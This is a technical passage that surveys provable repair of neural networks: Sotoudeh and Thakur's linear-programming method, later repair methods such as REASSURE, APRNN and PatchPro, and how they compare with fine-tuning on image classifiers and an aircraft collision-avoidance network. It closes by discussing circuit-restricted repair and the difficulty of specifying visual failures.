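The proof covers only changes to the chosen layer of the decoupled network. Suppose the specification for the two-ReLU network is that y must be at least 0.5 at x = −1. Both neurons are off there, so the output is 0 whatever the output weights are. Changing the first layer of the value copy doesn't help either, because the activation copy keeps both neurons off. The solver will therefore report, for each layer, that no repair exists. Yet an ordinary network could meet the specification if the weight inside the first ReLU changed from 1 to −1. That neuron would then compute ReLU(−x), so y would be 1 at x = −1, although the change would make the output wrong for positive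 x.

Whether a solution exists also depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. A linear program can't express "either of these two labels is acceptable", so the engineer has to choose one of them for each input. If the program then has no solution, a different choice of labels might have one.

### Photographs, foggy digits and aircraft

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three networks. The table describes the largest specification for each. Drawdown is in percentage points.

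| | SqueezeNet | Digit classifier | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 727,626 | 88,010 | 13,350 |
| Specification | 752 photographs | 100 lines between images | 10 two-dimensional slices |
| Points in the linear program | 752 | 16,024 | over 150,000 |
| Layers with a repair | 7 of 10 | both layers tried | the last layer only |
| Generalisation to similar inputs | not measured | 42.9 or 46.0 points | 94.7% of errors corrected |
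| Drawdown | 5.3 | 2.4 or 5.9 | 0 |
| Time | 8 min 28 s | 10 min 56 s or 18 s | 21 s |

The researchers cut SqueezeNet, a convolutional classifier, down to nine ImageNet classes. They used 752 photographs from a collection that Hendrycks and colleagues built out of images a ResNet-50 got wrong. SqueezeNet labelled only 18.6 per cent of them correctly before the repair and all of them afterwards. For the full set, the solver proved that two layers had no repair and ran out of time on another.

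Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the failing images, also corrected all 752, but with a drawdown of 13.4 or 15.4 points depending on the settings. The provable repair's drawdown of 5.3 points is for the best layer, which the researchers chose by comparing drawdowns on the same 500 or so photographs. Repairing early layers could do much more damage. Trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours.

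Correcting every photograph is not very impressive, because the solver only had to satisfy about 6,000 inequalities, eight per image for nine classes, by changing a layer of a network with over 700,000 parameters. The experiment corrected about 600 separate mistakes rather than a failure mode. The images share no feature that would define which other photographs are similar, so Sotoudeh and Thakur couldn't measure whether the repair helped with similar ones.

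The digit experiment does involve a failure mode, since the network was 96.5 per cent accurate on clean MNIST digits but only 19.5 per cent accurate on digits with artificial fog. Each line in the specification runs from a clean digit to its foggy version, and every blend of the two must get the same label. The repair guaranteed this for every one of the infinitely many images on 100 lines. Accuracy on 10,000 foggy test digits rose to 62.4 per cent when one layer was repaired and 65.5 per cent when the other was, so the repaired networks still got more than a third of new foggy digits wrong.

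On this task, fine-tuning with good settings generalised better. With the same number of sampled points, it reached 79.5 per cent accuracy on foggy digits in 1.6 seconds, with a drawdown of 3.2 points. Its advantage in generalisation was 14 to 17 points, and its drawdown fell between those of the two provable repairs, although Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the advantage as slight and the drawdown as higher. Fine-tuning is less dependable, however. With other settings, its drawdown on the same task was 31.4 points, and on the 50-line version it ended up close to random guessing. It also gives no guarantee for points between its samples. With only ten lines, the provable repair did better on both generalisation and drawdown.

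The third network, from a family called ACAS Xu, takes five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft and gives one of five instructions. It violated a safety property that allows only two of the instructions in certain situations. The repair corrected all ten slices and 5,176 of 5,466 other violations. It introduced no violations among 5,466 inputs that had satisfied the property. These inputs have no labelled answers, so the test could check only whether the instructions satisfied the property. The repaired network may give a different permitted instruction than before.

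Ordinary fine-tuning broke 650 of the correct inputs. A version that changed only one of the last two layers corrected all 5,466 other violations and broke fewer than 1 per cent of the correct inputs. It did better than the provable repair on these measures, but the resulting network still violated the property at 10 to 50 of the points sampled from the slices it was supposed to repair.

The proof for this network may have a gap. A linear program can't express the requirement that either of two instructions may win, so Sotoudeh and Thakur required one at each corner, whichever of the two scored higher before the repair. The corner argument works only if all corners of a region have the same requirement. Suppose three instructions, of which only the first two are allowed, have scores of 10, 0 and 9 at one corner and 0, 10 and 9 at another. An allowed instruction wins at both corners, but halfway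 between them the scores are 5, 5 and 9, so the forbidden one wins. In describing the experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur don't mention checking that each region's corners have the same requirement. Splitting any region where they differ would fix this.

The regions are also thin. A line has no volume in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and a flat slice has none in a five-dimensional space. The method relies on a program that computes linear regions efficiently only in one or two dimensions. A box that lets every MNIST pixel vary independently has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a 237-digit number, even before the network's own regions divide it further.

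### What later methods guarantee

Retraining can also produce a network that is proved safe. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) calculate all the outputs a ReLU network can produce over a region of inputs. They trace the unsafe outputs back to the inputs that cause them, add examples of those inputs to the training data, retrain, and repeat until a verifier proves the network safe and it performs well enough. They report repairing every network they tried, for aircraft collision avoidance and rocket landing, with negligible loss of performance.

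The repair produces an ordinary network, and the proof covers the property's whole input region rather than only slices of it. But the process may never finish, and failing to find a repair doesn't prove that none exists. With n ReLUs, the calculation may also have to track up to 2ⁿ separate sets of outputs, so the method suits small controllers better than image classifiers.

Several methods build more directly on provable repair. REASSURE adds a small patch network for the linear region that contains the error, to keep behaviour elsewhere the same or nearly the same. APRNN keeps the network's architecture, so the repaired network doesn't need a second copy to control the switches. Both check corners, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do. Provable editing by linear relaxation instead encloses the network's outputs between linear bounds, much as α,β-CROWN does, and solves for weights that keep the bounds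 within the specification. This avoids listing corners, but because the bounds are loose, it may miss a repair that exists.

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces PatchPro. For each image that an attacker has managed to alter, PatchPro takes the box of all images within a distance r of the original in every pixel. It then trains a small patch network for that box and adds the patch's output to the original network's scores. The training loss is an upper bound on how far any wrong label's score can exceed the right label's score in the box, so a loss of zero proves the repair for the whole box. If training stalls, the program splits the box and tries again. If it still has no proof after a fixed number of rounds, it returns the network without one.

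Chi and colleagues compared these methods on a convolutional MNIST network with 200 altered images and r = 0.1. They also included TRADES, a retraining method without a proof.

| Method | Altered images corrected | Other altered versions corrected | Images that survive a new attack | Drawdown (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 100% | 73.2% | 0% | 2.2 | 41 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 13.0% | 0% | 0 | 1,801 s |
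| APRNN | 100% | 46.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 179 s |
| TRADES | 91.5% | 96.5% | 62.0% | 0.4 | 18 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 75 s |

REASSURE had no drawdown but corrected few other altered versions of the same images, as expected from a method that changes so little. The first three methods gave the right label for the 200 altered images, but a new attack on the repaired network succeeded on almost all of these images. The methods' specifications seem to have contained only the altered images, because full boxes would have had far too many corners.

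PatchPro's perfect results are easier to achieve than they look, and the proof, though valid, doesn't show that the system has become better at recognising digits. The correct label for each box is already known. A separate program, the indicator, checks which box an image falls in and turns on the patch for that box. A patch that added 1,000 to the correct label's score would also satisfy the specification, as long as the original scores in the box never differed by 1,000 or more.

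For images outside the boxes, PatchPro turns on the patches for the label that the original network gave the unaltered image, and keeps the same patches on for all altered versions. This made 98.2 per cent of MNIST test images resistant to attack in the setting above. In practice, an attacker would submit only the altered image, so the system wouldn't know the original label. Chi and colleagues suggest recovering it with a separate detector, but their proof doesn't cover this step. On CIFAR-10, the share of resistant images was 93.4 per cent for one network and 88.3 per cent for another, whatever the value of r or the number of patches. These figures equal the two networks' accuracies on clean images, which suggests that the patches mostly keep the output the same as the label given to the clean image.

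The two CIFAR-10 networks, VGG19 and ResNet18, are also too large for the proof. PatchPro instead repairs their final layers, using a box around the internal values that sampled attacks produced. Other images in the original pixel box may produce values outside this inner box, so the repair has no provable guarantee, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. Their repairs of larger networks trained on Tiny ImageNet have the same limitation. The MNIST network was therefore the only convolutional network they repaired with a claimed proof over whole boxes of pixels. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a more realistic classifier, SqueezeNet, but proved the repair only for individual photographs.

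The VGG19 experiments also show that a proof about a few images guarantees little about the rest. With 1,000 altered images and the larger of two values of r, APRNN corrected every altered image but lowered accuracy on clean images by 82.1 points, to about 11 per cent, which is close to random guessing among ten classes. On 35 ACAS Xu networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method met its specification every time but changed the instruction on an average of 88.8 per cent of test inputs. REASSURE changed 85.1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its aim of locality unless most of the test inputs lay in regions that it had patched. These results come from a competing team, which tested a different safety property from the one in Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment.

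### Limiting a repair to a circuit

None of these repairs used a circuit to decide which weights to change. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the layers in turn, and Chi and colleagues picked a late layer by rule of thumb. NNrepair comes closest, since it changes only suspect connections, but it doesn't test whether those connections cause the error.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method would need only a small change to repair just the weights in a circuit. Its linear program has one variable for the change to each weight in the layer, so an engineer could fix the variables for weights outside the circuit at zero. A convolutional filter has few weights, which would keep the program small. Including correctly labelled images in the specification would limit the harm to the network's other predictions.

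If the solver finds no solution, no change to the circuit's weights in that layer can correct the errors while the switches stay fixed. If it finds one, the engineer should repeat the test with random groups of the same number of filters. Suppose a circuit has five filters in a layer, and changing their weights lets the solver correct 20 mislabelled photographs. If it can do the same with 90 out of 100 random groups of five, this is no evidence that the circuit caused the errors. If it succeeds with only two of the random groups, the circuit probably matters. The engineer could also compare the size of the smallest repair for the circuit with that for the random groups.

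The verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used to prove circuits faithful could help to choose which circuit to repair. However, the two kinds of proof don't easily cover the same inputs, because the verifiers work on boxes of pixel values and the corner method can handle only points, lines and flat slices. An engineer could still repair the circuit along lines inside a box and then use a verifier to check the whole box.

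### Specifying a visual failure

Every guarantee in this section covers the inputs in the specification. For the aircraft network, engineers can write the dangerous situations as ranges of the five input numbers. For fairness on tabular data, the subject of work such as *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), they might require that changing one column leave the decision the same. No such description exists for "all photographs of waterbirds on land". A program that could identify exactly which grids of pixels show a waterbird would already solve the network's problem. Usman and colleagues cite the lack of formal specifications for image classification as a reason better accuracy is hard to guarantee.

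Researchers therefore use substitutes, each of which leaves out most of the failure mode. A list of photographs covers only those photographs. A box around a photograph adds nearly identical images, but not a second photograph of the same bird. Even shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can turn a dark pixel next to an edge into a bright one, a much bigger change than the box allows.

A line can represent one kind of change to one image. For the apple labelled "iPod", a line from the clean photograph to the one with the note would cover every level of the note's transparency, but not different handwriting or a note in a different place. A line between two photographs with the note in different places wouldn't cover the positions in between, because its midpoint shows two faint notes instead of one note halfway between them. A specification for all positions would need a separate line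 for each position, photograph and style of writing.

An engineer could instead write the specification in terms of the network's own features, such as requiring that the label stay the same however active the text filters are. A solver could prove this for the layers after those filters. But the proof would apply to real notes only if the notes affected nothing except those filters, and researchers can check that only by testing the network on photographs.

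A planted trigger comes closest to having an exact definition because its shape, colour and position are fixed. The specification could require that adding the trigger changes no class score by more than a set amount. For any given photograph, this is a linear condition on the weight changes, so Sotoudeh and Thakur's method could be extended to include it. The solver would still need a list of photographs. For photographs not on the list, the engineer would have to test the repaired network with and without the trigger.
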